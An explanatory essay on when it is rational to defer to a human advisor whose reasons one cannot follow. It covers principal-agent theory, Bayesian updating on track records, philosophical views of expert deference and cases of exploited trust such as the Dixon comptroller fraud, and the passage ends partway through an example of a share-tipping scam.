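# Deferring to an advisor whose reasons you cannot follow: exploitation, the principal-agent problem and when trust is rational

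## What is the problem with advice you cannot follow?

Deference means following a recommendation because of who gives it, without being able to judge the reasons for it. Patients defer to doctors, clients to lawyers, and most car owners to mechanics. In economics, the principal is the person who must decide and who bears the result of following the advice. The advisor is the better-informed party who recommends an action. An advisor is one kind of agent, a wider term for anyone who acts for or advises a principal and may have interests of their own.

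Suppose a factory's chief engineer proposes changes to the production line, and the manager has no training in engineering and cannot judge the proposals by reading them. The manager approved the first few after long meetings, and each saved money. The manager approved later ones faster, and now signs whatever the engineer brings. If asked why a particular machine had to go, the manager could only answer that the engineer said so and has been right before.

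Many departments run this way, and it is not obviously foolish. *Deferring*, an essay posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses the term "epistemic deferring" for giving someone else's view more weight than your own because you think they are in a position to know better. Deferring to authority, by contrast, means going along with a view because a boss, a law or a social expectation requires it. The manager in the factory outranks the engineer, so the manager's deference is purely epistemic and rests on a belief about what the engineer knows.

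A problem with that belief came up on the same forum, in the comments on an essay by the therapist Daystar Eld. *You are not too “irrational” to know your preferences* (2024) argues that people should not give up what they want because somebody cleverer calls it irrational. The critic must first show that they understand your goals, and then that they have information you lack. If you still do not see the point, Eld wrote, "convincing you is their job". A commenter replied that the critic's recommendations might keep looking good in retrospect even if you were not convinced, in which case perhaps you are bad at understanding or they are bad at explaining.

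But the commenter saw that anyone who reasons this way is open to exploitation, which means using trust already given to steer the principal to a choice that serves the advisor and harms the principal. An advisor could deliberately make good recommendations with poor explanations, wait until the principal trusts them, and then start mixing in harmful ones. Normally an explanation that suddenly makes no sense is a warning, but a principal who is used to poor explanations won't notice a change.

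The commenter did not want to run this risk in a community, but thought a workplace could manage it, because a boss can skip some of the details of an employee's recommendations and fire the employee if the results are bad enough. The commenter then admitted that employees quite commonly act in their own interest, which leaves what economists call a principal-agent problem. It is hard to get an agent to serve a principal when the two want different things and the agent knows more. The reply does not solve the puzzle, because the threat of dismissal restrains an engineer who wants to keep the job much more than one who is planning a single large betrayal and expects to leave afterwards.

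### Ability and interests

Advice can fail because the advisor does not know what is best for the principal, or because the advisor knows and recommends something else. Competence is how often the advisor correctly judges what is best for the principal. Alignment of interests is how much the advisor wants what the principal wants.

In the *Rhetoric* (in *The Complete Aristotle*), Aristotle gave three causes of bad advice. Some speakers lack good sense and form a false opinion. Others form a true opinion but, because of bad character, do not say what they think. Still others are sensible and upright but lack goodwill towards their hearers, so they may not recommend the best course. Only the first cause is a failure of competence. In the other two cases, the speaker's judgement is sound but the advice may not reflect it. Aristotle added that audiences trust anyone they think has good sense,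 good character and goodwill, and he went on to explain how speakers can make themselves seem sensible and good.

Sperber et al. (2010), in a paper on epistemic vigilance, held that the major problem with information from other people is their interests and honesty, not their competence. Other people's interests often overlap with ours but rarely match them exactly, and in a variety of situations misleading us serves them best. This ranking is most plausible on topics where speakers are largely competent, such as their own families and streets, and less so for stock tips. Still, it corrects a habit among well-meaning people of treating deference as a search for whoever knows most. *Deferring* lists many ways deferring goes wrong, including picking the wrong expert, communicating too little and losing the chance to learn, but it doesn't include an advisor who misleads on purpose.

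A good track record, meaning the advisor's past recommendations together with their observed results, is better evidence of future competence than of future honesty. A recommendation normally turns out well only if the advisor judged correctly and also passed that judgement on, so each success is some evidence that both happened on that occasion. An engineer who understood the production line in March will still understand it in April, but the engineer's candour depends on what they stand to gain, which can change with every proposal. If the engineer had no stake in which of two pumps the firm bought, their honest advice about pumps is poor evidence of what they will recommend when a cousin bids for the contract.

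An advisor who did not care would skip the reading and get more things wrong, so a long run of good results is evidence against indifference. But the advisor may still be working hard because the eventual prize is large. Skill even helps such an advisor, since someone who knows which option is best usually also knows which bad options will look good.

Rita Crundwell was a competent official in Dixon, Illinois, a town of fewer than 16,000 people. She started at City Hall as a high-school student and in 1983 became comptroller, in charge of the city's accounts. According to Sawayda (2015), in *Fraud in Dixon Illinois*, her skills impressed everyone, and people with questions were told to "ask Rita". In 2011 the city commissioner praised her as someone who "looks after every tax dollar as if it were her own". By then she had been stealing from the city for two decades. According to the U.S.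 Attorney's Office, in *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*, she stole $53.7 million in total, and the yearly amount rose from about $181,000 in 1991 to a peak of $5.8 million in 2008.

Crundwell sat in the budget meetings and told council members that money was short because the economy was weak and the State of Illinois was behind in its payments. Dixon cut its budget accordingly. NPR Illinois (2012) reported that the story was easy to believe because the state was well known for failing to pay cities on time. Unlike the obscure explanations in the LessWrong comment, hers were easy for everybody to follow, but nobody checked them. Crundwell probably did not spend the 1970s being useful in order to steal in the 1990s, but an advisor can also exploit trust that they earned honestly, and the damage to the city would have been much the same either way.

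### What the principal cannot see

In *The Economics of Agency*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1984) sorted principal-agent problems by what the principal cannot observe. In a hidden-action problem, the principal cannot observe what the agent does. In a hidden-information problem, the agent acts on something that the principal has not observed, so the principal may see the action and still not know whether it was the right one. Duke University's lecture slides *Agency problems* (2025) give an everyday example of each. An executive who quietly spends shareholders' money on a posh office takes a hidden action, while a seller who passes off a used car as like new exploits hidden information. Many economists call hidden action "moral hazard" and hidden information "adverse selection", though Arrow thought that these insurance terms apply only to special cases.

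Advice is mainly a problem of hidden information. The manager can read the engineer's whole proposal but lacks the knowledge the engineer had when writing it. There is usually some hidden action as well, because the manager did not see whether the engineer compared six suppliers or copied one brochure. Arrow's own example of hidden action is the physician's diligence, which the patient cannot check because the physician knows more.

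This is a problem only when the two parties want different things. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* includes a conflict of interest in its definition of the hidden-action problem, meaning that one party can gain more only if the other does less well. The definition also covers actions that the principal can observe but a court could not verify. For example, a manager may be certain that the engineer cheated but have no evidence to show a judge.

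Arrow's further condition, that the agent's action must affect the outcome without completely determining it, bears directly on the idea of firing people for bad results. If the action did determine the outcome, the principal could infer it from the result. In practice luck also affects the outcome, so a bad result is only a hint of bad advice. Dixon's results were bad: Sawayda writes that the superintendent of the street department could not resurface streets or replace vehicles, and that Crundwell constantly told him the city did not have the money. But a recession and a late-paying state would have produced the same shortage, so the shortage alone did not implicate Crundwell.

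A city clerk, Kathe Swanson, made the discovery by looking at the accounts themselves. Crundwell normally told her which bank accounts to request. In 2011, while covering for Crundwell during a long absence, Swanson was in a hurry and asked the bank for every account in the city's name. She had never heard of one of them, and it showed payments for horses and jewellery.

An advisor can sometimes avoid relying on the principal's trust by giving reasons the principal can check. PERITIA's *Watch Dan Sperber on Trust versus Argument* summarises a lecture in which Sperber, a cognitive scientist, described argumentation as a way to overcome the limits of trust. An audience that doubts a speaker's good faith or competence may still accept an argument if it can assess the argument's soundness. A principal who cannot follow the reasons cannot make that assessment, and has to decide how much to trust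 the advisor's word alone.

### Cheap talk, reputation and equilibrium

Game theorists use the term cheap talk for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver cannot directly verify. Mazzarella and Vaccargiu discuss the example of a couple out for the evening, one of whom remarks that it is getting late for the babysitter. They may really be about to break their agreement with the babysitter, or the speaker may be bored and want to go home. If only the speaker made the arrangement, the other cannot check it on the spot, and the remark is as easy to make if it is false as if it is true. A listener can still learn from cheap talk, and how much depends on how far the two parties' interests agree. If both want to keep a good babysitter, they have reason to tell each other the truth about the time and to believe each other.

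An advisor's reputation is the probability that others assign to the advisor being honest or able, given the track record. When a mechanic opens a garage in a village, the neighbours may think it even odds that the work is any good. After a year of repairs that held, they may put it at nine in ten, though the mechanic's character need not have changed. Because a reputation consists of what the neighbours believe, both an honest mechanic and a dishonest one may find it worth building.

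An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing their own strategy alone. Arrow describes a scheme that pays each member of a team a fixed reward if total output reaches a target, and nothing if it falls short. For example, two colleagues might each get a bonus for finishing a job that takes ten hours of work in total. Working five hours each is an equilibrium, because if either works an hour less, both lose the bonus, and if either works an hour more, they gain nothing. A split of four and six hours is also an equilibrium, provided the bonus is worth six hours' work to the colleague who does more. Arrow concludes that such a scheme permits the best outcome but does not enforce it.

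Suppose a manager ignores all of an engineer's advice, and the engineer, knowing this, writes proposals without thinking. The manager then has no reason to start reading the proposals, and the engineer has no reason to start thinking about them, so this can continue indefinitely. Formal models in which an advisor builds trust in order to exploit it also have equilibria where the principal knows the advisor may betray them but rationally listens anyway.

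### Bayes' rule in odds form

How far should five good proposals in a row move the manager? Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 9 to 1 in favour of something correspond to a probability of 90%. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence came in, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the alternative is true.

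The first example concerns competence and uses invented numbers. The manager starts at even odds, 1 to 1, that the engineer is able. An able engineer's proposals succeed 90% of the time and a poor engineer's 50%, so each success multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If successes are independent given the engineer's ability, five in a row raise the odds to 1.8⁵, or about 18.9 to 1. The manager should then be about 95% sure that the engineer is able.

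The same five successes may not help the manager judge whether the engineer is honest. The manager starts at 9 to 1 in favor of honesty. The alternative is an equally able exploiter who is still building trust, and whose proposals therefore also succeed 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 however many proposals succeed. An impatient exploiter would be easier to rule out. If the exploiter slipped in enough bad proposals to succeed only 80% of the time, each success would multiply the odds of honesty by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and five would raise them to about 16 to 1, or 94%. The record's value as evidence of honesty therefore depends on how an exploiter would have behaved over the same period, which the manager has to guess.

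Poor explanations are evidence too. If six in ten honest engineers habitually explain things badly, and nine in ten exploiters do so on purpose, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, and odds of 9 to 1 that the engineer is honest fall to 6 to 1. The drop is modest because honest experts so often explain themselves badly. The manager should apply this factor once, not for each proposal, because further baffling memos from someone who always writes them add little evidence. On these numbers, if an exploiter would be patient enough to wait, the good results and the poor explanations together leave the manager about 86% sure that the engineer is honest, down from 90%.

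## When is it rational to follow a recommendation without its reasons?

A manager who is 86% sure of the engineer's honesty still has to decide whether to sign the next proposal. The sociologist James Coleman, in *Foundations of social theory* (1990), treated such decisions as bets. Let p be the probability that the advisor deserves trust, G what you gain by trusting if they do, and L what you lose if they don't. Trusting pays if

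pG > (1 − p)L

This is equivalent to p/(1 − p) > L/G, so the odds that the advisor deserves trust must exceed the ratio of the loss to the gain. A probability of 86% means odds of about 6 to 1, so the manager should sign if the possible loss is less than about six times the possible gain.

You have to measure both G and L against what you would do without the advice. Suppose a homeowner with a broken boiler would buy a new one for £2,000 without advice, and a heating engineer recommends a £300 repair. If the advice is good, the homeowner saves £1,700. If it is bad, the homeowner wastes £300 and then buys the new boiler anyway. Following the advice saves money on average if the probability that the engineer deserves trust is above 15%. A neighbour with the same broken boiler has worked out that the fault is a £50 valve and would replace it, so the neighbour has nothing to gain from the £300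 repair, however honest the engineer is.

A principal with poor alternatives should follow even a fairly doubtful advisor. A patient with no other hope of a cure can reasonably try a treatment that probably won't work, but exploiters have good reason to look for such patients.

### Error and exploitation

Coleman's p covers every way in which trust might turn out badly. It helps to treat error and exploitation separately, because they can cost very different amounts. Suppose an advisor's interests are aligned with the principal's with probability 0.95, and an aligned advisor is right 90% of the time. A right choice is worth +10 to the principal and a wrong one −10. Left alone, the principal would be guessing, which is worth 0 on average. An aligned advisor's recommendation is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. If exploitation would cost the principal X, following the recommendation pays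 when

0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × X > 0

which is true as long as X is below 152. You can get the same figure by multiplying the odds of alignment, 19 to 1, by the 8 that honest advice is worth. The manager's odds are only 6 to 1, which gives a limit of 48, or about five ordinary mistakes. The limit also depends on how well the principal could manage alone. A principal who would choose correctly 70% of the time without help already has a judgement worth 4, and for them the limit falls from 152 to 72.

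For large decisions, a small increase in the probability that the advisor is aligned matters more than a large increase in skill. If the aligned advisor in the example never made a mistake, the limit would rise from 152 to 190. If the advisor still made mistakes but the probability of alignment rose from 95% to 99%, the limit would rise to 792.

The principal cannot learn the size of X from this calculation, and past losses are a poor guide because an exploiter can choose when to act. An insurer can estimate next year's hail damage from previous years because the timing of hail does not depend on the value of the roofs. But an engineer whose worst proposal so far cost the firm 10 may have been waiting for the contract to build a new plant, where a bad recommendation could cost 1,000. In Dixon, the yearly theft grew about thirtyfold between 1991 and 2008, so an average over the early years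 would have greatly understated the city's potential loss.

The 5% chance of exploitation is also spread unevenly over decisions. A patient exploiter gives good advice on small matters and waits for the few decisions large enough to be worth exploiting. Following advice on small matters is therefore safer than the calculation implies, and following it on those large decisions is riskier. The principal should redo the calculation for each large decision, setting X to the most they could lose by following that recommendation. The 95% is itself a guess, which a layperson has to make from the advisor's track record and whatever else they can find out.

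### Letting someone else decide

Coleman's condition concerns a single choice. Philosophers who study deference ask more generally how your opinions must relate to an expert's before it makes sense to defer to that expert at all. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, answer that you defer to an expert when, whatever decision you might face, you would rather have the choice made with the expert's probabilities than with your own.

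An older answer is the Reflection principle. Write π for your probabilities, P for the expert's probabilities, whatever they are, and ρ for one particular set of probabilities that the expert might have. Reflection is the rule

π(· | P = ρ) = ρ

In words, if you learned exactly what the expert thinks, you would think the same. This causes a problem when the expert doubts their own expertise. Suppose a firm employs two structural engineers and wants to go by the opinion of whichever one knows more about clay soils. Nadia knows more, but she is only 70% sure that she does. If you suppose that the expert's opinions are Nadia's, you must be 100% sure that she is the expert. But Reflection also requires you to adopt all her opinions, including her 70%. You cannot do both, so under Reflection nobody could defer to an expert who might be modest in this way. That is a bad result, because many good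 experts have such doubts.

Some philosophers have tried to repair the principle with New Reflection, under which you adopt the opinion that the expert would have after learning that they are the expert. This removes the contradiction but also permits deferring to people who don't deserve it. Dorst and colleagues give an example with two possibilities, which we can imagine as a boiler that is either repairable or beyond repair. You think each equally likely. When the boiler is repairable, a hopeless heating engineer is 80% confident that it is beyond repair, and when it is beyond repair, they are 80% confident that it is repairable. If this engineer learned what "the expert" thinks, they could work out the truth by reversing it, and New Reflection concerns only that corrected opinion. So you can satisfy New Reflection while knowing that the engineer's actual opinion always favours the wrong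 answer. If the engineer placed even £10 bets for you, you would lose every time, whereas by guessing you would break even on average.

Suppose a better engineer is 90% confident that the boiler is repairable when it is, and 80% confident that it is beyond repair when it is. You are at 50% either way, so the engineer is closer to the truth than you in both cases and would win the even bet every time. The engineer would refuse a bet that wins £1 if the boiler is repairable and loses £20 if it isn't, so you could miss out on £1. But at 50% you would have refused too, so you are no worse off. You should be happy to give this engineer power of attorney, even though you don't satisfy Reflection. If you learned that the engineer was 90% confident that the boiler was repairable, you would be certain that it was.

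Dorst and colleagues call the condition that fits these cases Total Trust. Let X be any quantity, such as the cost of a repair or the payoff of a bet, and let t be any number. Write E(X) for the expert's estimate of X and E_π(X) for yours. You totally trust the expert if

E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

Totally trusting an expert means that if you learned only that the expert's estimate was at least t, your own estimate would be at least t as well. You don't have to match the expert's exact figure. Dorst and colleagues proved that you totally trust an expert exactly when you would let them make every decision for you.

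Trusting an expert on every yes-or-no question is not enough to make it rational to let them decide for you. In one of their examples there are three possibilities, to which you give probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. A bet pays 29 in the first case, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third, so you expect to lose 0.26 by taking it. You trust the expert on yes-or-no questions in the sense that learning they are at least, say, 70% confident of a proposition would make you at least 70% confident of it too. Yet every opinion the expert might hold favours taking the bet, so if you let them decide, you will take a bet on which you expect to lose.

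You have Total Trust in an expert exactly when you expect their estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable way of scoring accuracy. A scoring method is reasonable here if everyone expects their own honest estimate to score better than any other fixed estimate, so that nobody gains by misreporting. Doing better on one score is not enough, because you can expect an expert to do better on squared error, the most popular score, and still fail to trust them on some simple yes-or-no question.

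This argument depends on the model's assumption that the expert supplies only the probabilities and the payoffs are the principal's own. Someone who held your power of attorney could choose by their own payoffs instead. If the good heating engineer earns a commission on new boilers, they may be 90% confident that yours is repairable and still tell you to replace it. Total Trust fails when applied to what such an engineer says instead of what they believe. If they would claim to be 90% sure that you need a new boiler whatever the condition of yours, their claim gives you no reason to change your estimate from 50%.

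The assumption also requires the advisor to know what the principal wants, so honesty alone does not satisfy it. Popowicz, in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, gives the example of a patient who might prefer a shorter life of better quality to the longest life possible. A doctor who does not know this may recommend the wrong treatment even after estimating the probabilities correctly. Economists have separate models of delegation to someone whose preferences differ from the principal's.

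### Hearing advice without having to follow it

Few clients give their advisors power of attorney. Most hear the advice and then decide for themselves, which is much safer when they are unsure of the advisor's interests. The statistician I. J. Good gave the standard argument for this in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes his proof that a coherent decision-maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Frank Ramsey had already reached the result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson had made a similar argument in 1931.

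The proof rests on a simple observation. Whatever the advisor says, you can still do what you would have done anyway. So for each possible message, your best response is at least as good as your original plan, and the average over all messages must be at least as good too. In symbols, with e standing for a possible message and A for an available action,

Σ Pr(e) × max EU(A | e) ≥ max Σ Pr(e) × EU(A | e)

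where EU is expected utility. On the left, you choose the best action after hearing each message. On the right, you choose one action in advance and stick to it.

If the advisor in the earlier example is aligned with probability 0.95 and the principal loses 200 when exploited, a principal who has promised to follow the advice expects 7.6 − 10 = −2.4. A principal who is free to ignore the advice can guess instead, and so expects at least 0. They do better than 0 if they can also tell harmless recommendations from dangerous ones, perhaps only by how much money is involved.

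This freedom is useful even when you don't doubt the advisor's honesty. *Local Trust*, a LessWrong essay that builds on the work of Dorst and colleagues, gives the example of a weather forecaster called Alice. Before hearing from her, you think there is a 40% chance of rain. If you learned only that she was at least 75% confident of rain, you would raise your estimate to 75%. If you learned that she was exactly 75% confident, you would raise it to 70%, because you think she overstates a little at that level.

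Suppose a bet pays £28 if it rains and loses £72 if it doesn't. If you thought the chance of rain was 40%, you would not take it. Alice would take it whenever she was at least 75% confident of rain, and on those days you would gain £3 on average, so you should prefer her judgement to your own unaided judgement. But when she is exactly 75% confident, the bet loses £2 on average by your revised estimate, so it would be better still to hear her forecast first and bet only when she is certain. *Local Trust* draws the same conclusion about doctors. You should prefer a doctor's probability to the one you had before the appointment, but prefer the one you reach after hearing the doctor to both.

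*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a post on a philosophy blog, rejects the theorem as a general truth and examines what its proof assumes. The information must be free, which a lawyer's advice usually isn't. Asking for it must not change the relevant facts, as it would if a seller raised the price on seeing you arrive with a surveyor. You must also revise your beliefs by Bayes' rule. The theorem concerns only what you expect given your own beliefs, so a principal who thinks an exploiter is almost certainly honest will expect to gain from listening but may lose a great deal.

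### Should the advisor's word replace your own reasons?

A principal who is free to decide still has to choose how to treat their own opinion. Suppose you think your roof is sound and a roofer tells you it isn't. You could weigh the roofer's word against your own reasons, or put your reasons aside and believe the roofer.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski favour putting your own reasons aside when you defer to an authority. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes both at length before arguing against their view. Zagzebski holds that an authority's word "preempts" your other reasons, which means that it replaces them rather than adding to them. For example, a driver in a hurry who stops at a red light because the law requires it still knows about the hurry, but does not weigh it against the law.

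Their main argument is that if an authority has a better track record than you, overruling it pulls your results back towards your own lower standard. Suppose an advisor answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a client 60%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 42 questions out of 100, and the advisor will be right on 36 of those. Unless the client can tell which six the advisor got wrong, overruling the advisor is a mistake. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to choose green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green on about 75% of the flashes, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time.

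Lackey replies that you can follow an authority every time without discarding your own reasons. If you gave the authority's word so much weight that it always won, you would get the same results as the rats. A better policy is to follow the authority except when what they say is highly doubtful. You need your own reasons to apply this policy, because you can only judge a claim doubtful in light of other things you believe. Lackey thinks we should treat every expert as jurors treat an expert witness, whose testimony they weigh along with the other evidence.

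Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, has a stronger argument for replacement. Suppose a pupil hears that Einstein denied that two events are always either simultaneous or not. This conflicts with everything the pupil has experienced, but Einstein had the same everyday experience and was much better at judging what it showed. If the pupil counts that experience against Einstein's verdict, they count it twice, and the result will probably be worse than the verdict itself. Popowicz makes a similar argument with numbers. If an authority gives a claim a probability of 0.78 and you average in your own doubts, your estimate will be lower than that of the person who was more likely to have the figure right.

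Grundmann says the argument fails if you have reason to think that you hold relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside their field, or that the same evidence supports more than one reasonable answer. He regards such cases as atypical, but that seems too optimistic about ordinary advice. Popowicz points out that a layperson knows nothing about quarks that a physicist doesn't, whereas a patient knows their own symptoms and the doctor may not. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński. As a trainee pilot, he had carefully calculated that he should fly a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to take a different route at 5,500 feet, and left without explaining. Bocheński obeyed, but he had no way of knowing whether the instructor had considered the reasons for his original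 plan.

Jäger also reports Katherine Dormandy's argument that two independent reasons support a conclusion better than one. Suppose you start at even odds that your car needs new brakes. A mechanic says it does, and you think the mechanic is nine times as likely to say so if it's true as if it's false, so your odds become 9 to 1, or 90%. You have also heard a grinding noise on steep hills, which is 1.5 times as likely if the brakes are worn. If the mechanic tested the car only on flat roads and never heard of the noise, the noise raises your odds to 13.5 to 1, or 93%. If you described the noise and the mechanic took it into account, you should stay at 90%.

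Weighing evidence properly includes asking whether the advisor has already used it. If they have, your own reason no longer counts, as Grundmann wants, so replacing your reasons is a special case of weighing them. This seems to settle most of the dispute. Jäger and Dormandy hold a moderate view of this kind, on which replacing your reasons can be right if, for example, you are clueless and the advisor is known to be highly reliable. Lackey thinks it is never right to replace them.

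Another philosopher, Arnon Keren, defends replacement by appealing to the nature of trust. In Jäger's summary, Keren holds that trusting a speaker means lowering your guard, and that a listener who still weighs their own reasons is taking precautions against the speaker. Jäger answers that trust comes in degrees, so you can lower your guard only partly. If Keren's description of trust is accurate, as it may well be, a principal who suspects exploitation has good reason not to trust in that sense.

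### The doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour

Zagzebski imagines a doctor who prescribes you 4,000 pills an hour for life, which is more than one a second. If the doctor's word replaces your own medical opinions, you seem to have no grounds to refuse. She answers that you are more certain that you shouldn't take so many pills than that the doctor is a good guide to your health, so you stop regarding the doctor as an authority.

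Lackey and Grundmann both find this answer inadequate, though they disagree about almost everything else. Comparing your confidence about the pills with your confidence in the doctor means weighing one against the other, which Zagzebski had ruled out. Grundmann adds that a reason that has been replaced no longer has any weight, so it cannot overturn anything. He compares this to seeing objects that look red and then learning that they are under a red lamp. However red the objects look, their appearance cannot show that there is no lamp.

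Grundmann's own solution is that the doctor's word replaces only your medical reasons. You may still use other kinds of evidence, especially what you know about other doctors. If other doctors prescribed that many pills, you would have heard about it, so your doctor is probably in a tiny minority. Grundmann accepts that it could be rational to take the pills in an isolated community with no news of other doctors, because the patient would lack this evidence. Many readers will find this hard to believe.

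Grundmann considers whether the patient might believe the doctor and still refuse to act, because so much is at stake. He objects that this reason would apply equally to every medical recommendation. That can't be right, since two pills a day could not do nearly as much harm as 4,000 an hour, and in Coleman's condition a larger potential loss (L) requires a higher probability that the advisor is trustworthy (p). Grundmann has trouble appealing to this difference because the danger of an overdose is a medical fact, and on his view the patient may not weigh it against the doctor's recommendation.

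A patient who weighs the evidence avoids this difficulty. Suppose they think that a treatment might require so many pills in one case in a billion, and that a doctor makes an error this large in one prescription in 100,000. When they hear the prescription, they should think an error is 10,000 times as likely as a genuine need. They can reject the advice and have a good idea of what went wrong, even if they can't consult another doctor.

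Grundmann is right, however, that advice can sound absurd and be correct. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that has no prize behind it, and the contestant may then switch to the third. About 85% of people keep their first choice, although switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds. Laypeople who rejected all advice that felt wrong would reject the advice to switch. Someone who weighs the evidence can accept it, because a hunch about doors is weak evidence, and the word of mathematicians who have both proved the answer and confirmed it by simulation should easily outweigh it.

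### Protection against an exploiter

An exploiter will recommend something that an honest advisor might also recommend, such as a new roof, rather than 4,000 pills an hour. Suppose honest roofers recommend a new roof for 5% of houses like yours, while exploiters recommend one for 50%. You began with odds of 19 to 1 that your roofer was honest. The recommendation lowers them to 1.9 to 1, a probability of about 66%, and the loss at which following the advice stops being worthwhile falls from 152 to about 15. So what an advisor recommends is evidence about their honesty, even when you can't judge whether the advice is good.

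Followers of Grundmann can use this evidence, because what roofers usually recommend is a fact about roofers that you can learn without knowing anything about roofing. If they discover that the roofer has taken a bribe, they can use that too. But if you have been up to the attic and found it completely dry, that is a reason about roofs, and on Grundmann's view the roofer's word should replace it. Grundmann grants that an expert might be bribed or joking, but holds that you would need separate evidence of this, just as you couldn't use the redness of the objects to show that someone had lied about the lamp.

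The comparison with the lamp fails here. Objects look red under a red lamp whatever their colour, so their looking red is no sign that anyone lied. But a dry attic is much more common under a sound roof than under a failing one, so finding one is evidence that the roofer is lying. If it is four times as common, the odds that the roofer is honest fall below even.

The argument for replacement also has a gap. It assumes that the expert has already considered your evidence and assessed it better than you could, which is a claim about what the expert believes. Grundmann deliberately leaves open whether an expert's "judgement" is a belief or a statement, and this makes no difference if the expert is sincere. But an exploitative roofer may have noticed the dry attic, drawn the right conclusion from it and told you the opposite. Your evidence then informed the roofer's belief but not the advice,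 so you don't count it twice by using it now.

Weighing therefore protects a client better than replacement, at least when the advisor is exploiting them. But clients are bad at weighing. A dry attic may only mean that it hasn't rained from the west lately, and a homeowner who relies on it will sometimes turn down a roof they need. Grundmann cites research by Justin Kruger and David Dunning in which incompetent people were unaware of their incompetence, and such people will find good advice outrageous more often than they should. Weighing also does little to protect a client who has almost no reasons of their own. The factory manager has no opinion about pumps, and would sign the same proposals on either view.

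Clients can be partly responsible for that condition. Lackey warns that people who let an authority's word replace their own reasons stop looking for evidence, and so have little of their own to go on if they later reject the authority. For example, a homeowner who has believed the same roofer for twenty years may never have inspected the attic.

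## What can a track record tell a layperson?

A homeowner who has never been up to the attic still knows whether the roof leaked last winter. For many people, results like this are the only evidence about an advisor that they can check themselves. The strength of this evidence depends on what else could have produced the same results.

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that you can rationally believe something without having any of the evidence for it, if you have good reasons to think someone else has it. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. They had to take each other's word, much as a layperson takes a physicist's.

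Hardwig concluded that a layperson should normally let the expert have the last word. A patient may raise an objection, but only someone with the doctor's training can judge whether it is a good one. Asking the right questions might expose a few quacks, "but only the more obvious ones". Asking other doctors helps, though the patient then has to rely on them too. But Hardwig allowed laypeople to refuse to defer if they think the expert is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. He noticed that such suspicions matter more to a layperson than to the expert's peers, who will catch a dishonest colleague by testing the argument itself.

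### Five kinds of evidence

Hardwig called this sort of trust blind, but Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought that too pessimistic. He listed five kinds of evidence that might help a layperson choose between two experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to assess experts (including degrees and licences), the experts' interests and biases, and their past results. An impostor can fake or get round the first four.

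Laypeople usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or whether they support the conclusion. Goldman suggested that they could still watch two experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. But he admitted that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are, so an impostor can pass this test with practice.

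Agreement is easy to fake if the impostor has followers. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes. A hundred disciples add nothing to the guru's word, even if they are right exactly as often as the guru is. In general, if expert X believes a claim, the agreement of expert Y is further evidence for it only if

Pr(Y believes it | X believes it and it is true) > Pr(Y believes it | X believes it and it is false)

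Suppose you start at even odds that a house has damp, and two surveyors who are each right 80% of the time both say that it does. The odds rise to 16 to 1 if they inspected the house independently, but only to 4 to 1 if the second surveyor signs whatever the first one writes.

Credentials are harder to forge, at least where a licensing body keeps a public register. But they show only that the holder satisfied the examiners, and an exploiter can hold a genuine medical degree. Goldman thought that laypeople could often find out about an advisor's interests. He cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may reflect which drugs the companies chose to test. Everyone knew who had paid for those reports, however, whereas an engineer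 can keep quiet about a cousin who is bidding for a contract.

Goldman thought that past results might be the best of the five kinds of evidence, though a layperson who can't judge the expert's subject may seem unable to tell whether the expert was right. His answer is that a question can be beyond a layperson at one time and easy later. In 2001, few people could have said whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will be able to tell. Similarly, you may not know how to repair an air conditioner but can see that it works again after the repairer has left. A fair test would also compare it with units that nobody repaired, since some faults clear up by themselves.

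A correct answer is less likely to be a lucky guess when there are many possible answers. A doctor who picks a medicine that works has chosen from tens of thousands. Picking the one correct option from 1,024 equally likely ones by luck is as improbable as guessing correctly ten times in a row whether a share price will rise or fall. Goldman added that once laypeople have identified a few real experts by their results, they can put some trust in the people those experts train or recommend. An expert's training or recommendation is much better evidence of competence than of honesty, because a teacher sees a pupil's work but may know little about what the pupil will later stand to gain.

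Checkable results are often missing. Goldman notes that jurors cannot look up the track records of the expert witnesses they hear. A coach of schoolteachers, commenting on the LessWrong essay *Evaluating expertise: a clear box model*, wrote that data on teachers' performance are nearly always noisy, irrelevant or biased, and that even in golf, where players record everything, it is nearly impossible to know which instructors get results. For some services, clients never find out how good the work was.

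### The tipster with a perfect record

Suppose a tipster who knows nothing about shares writes to 1,024 people. Half the letters predict that a certain share will rise this week, and half that it will fall. The tipster writes again only to the 512 people who received the correct prediction, and again sends opposite predictions to the two halves. After ten rounds, one person has received ten correct predictions. The tipster offers to sell this person an eleventh prediction for a large fee.

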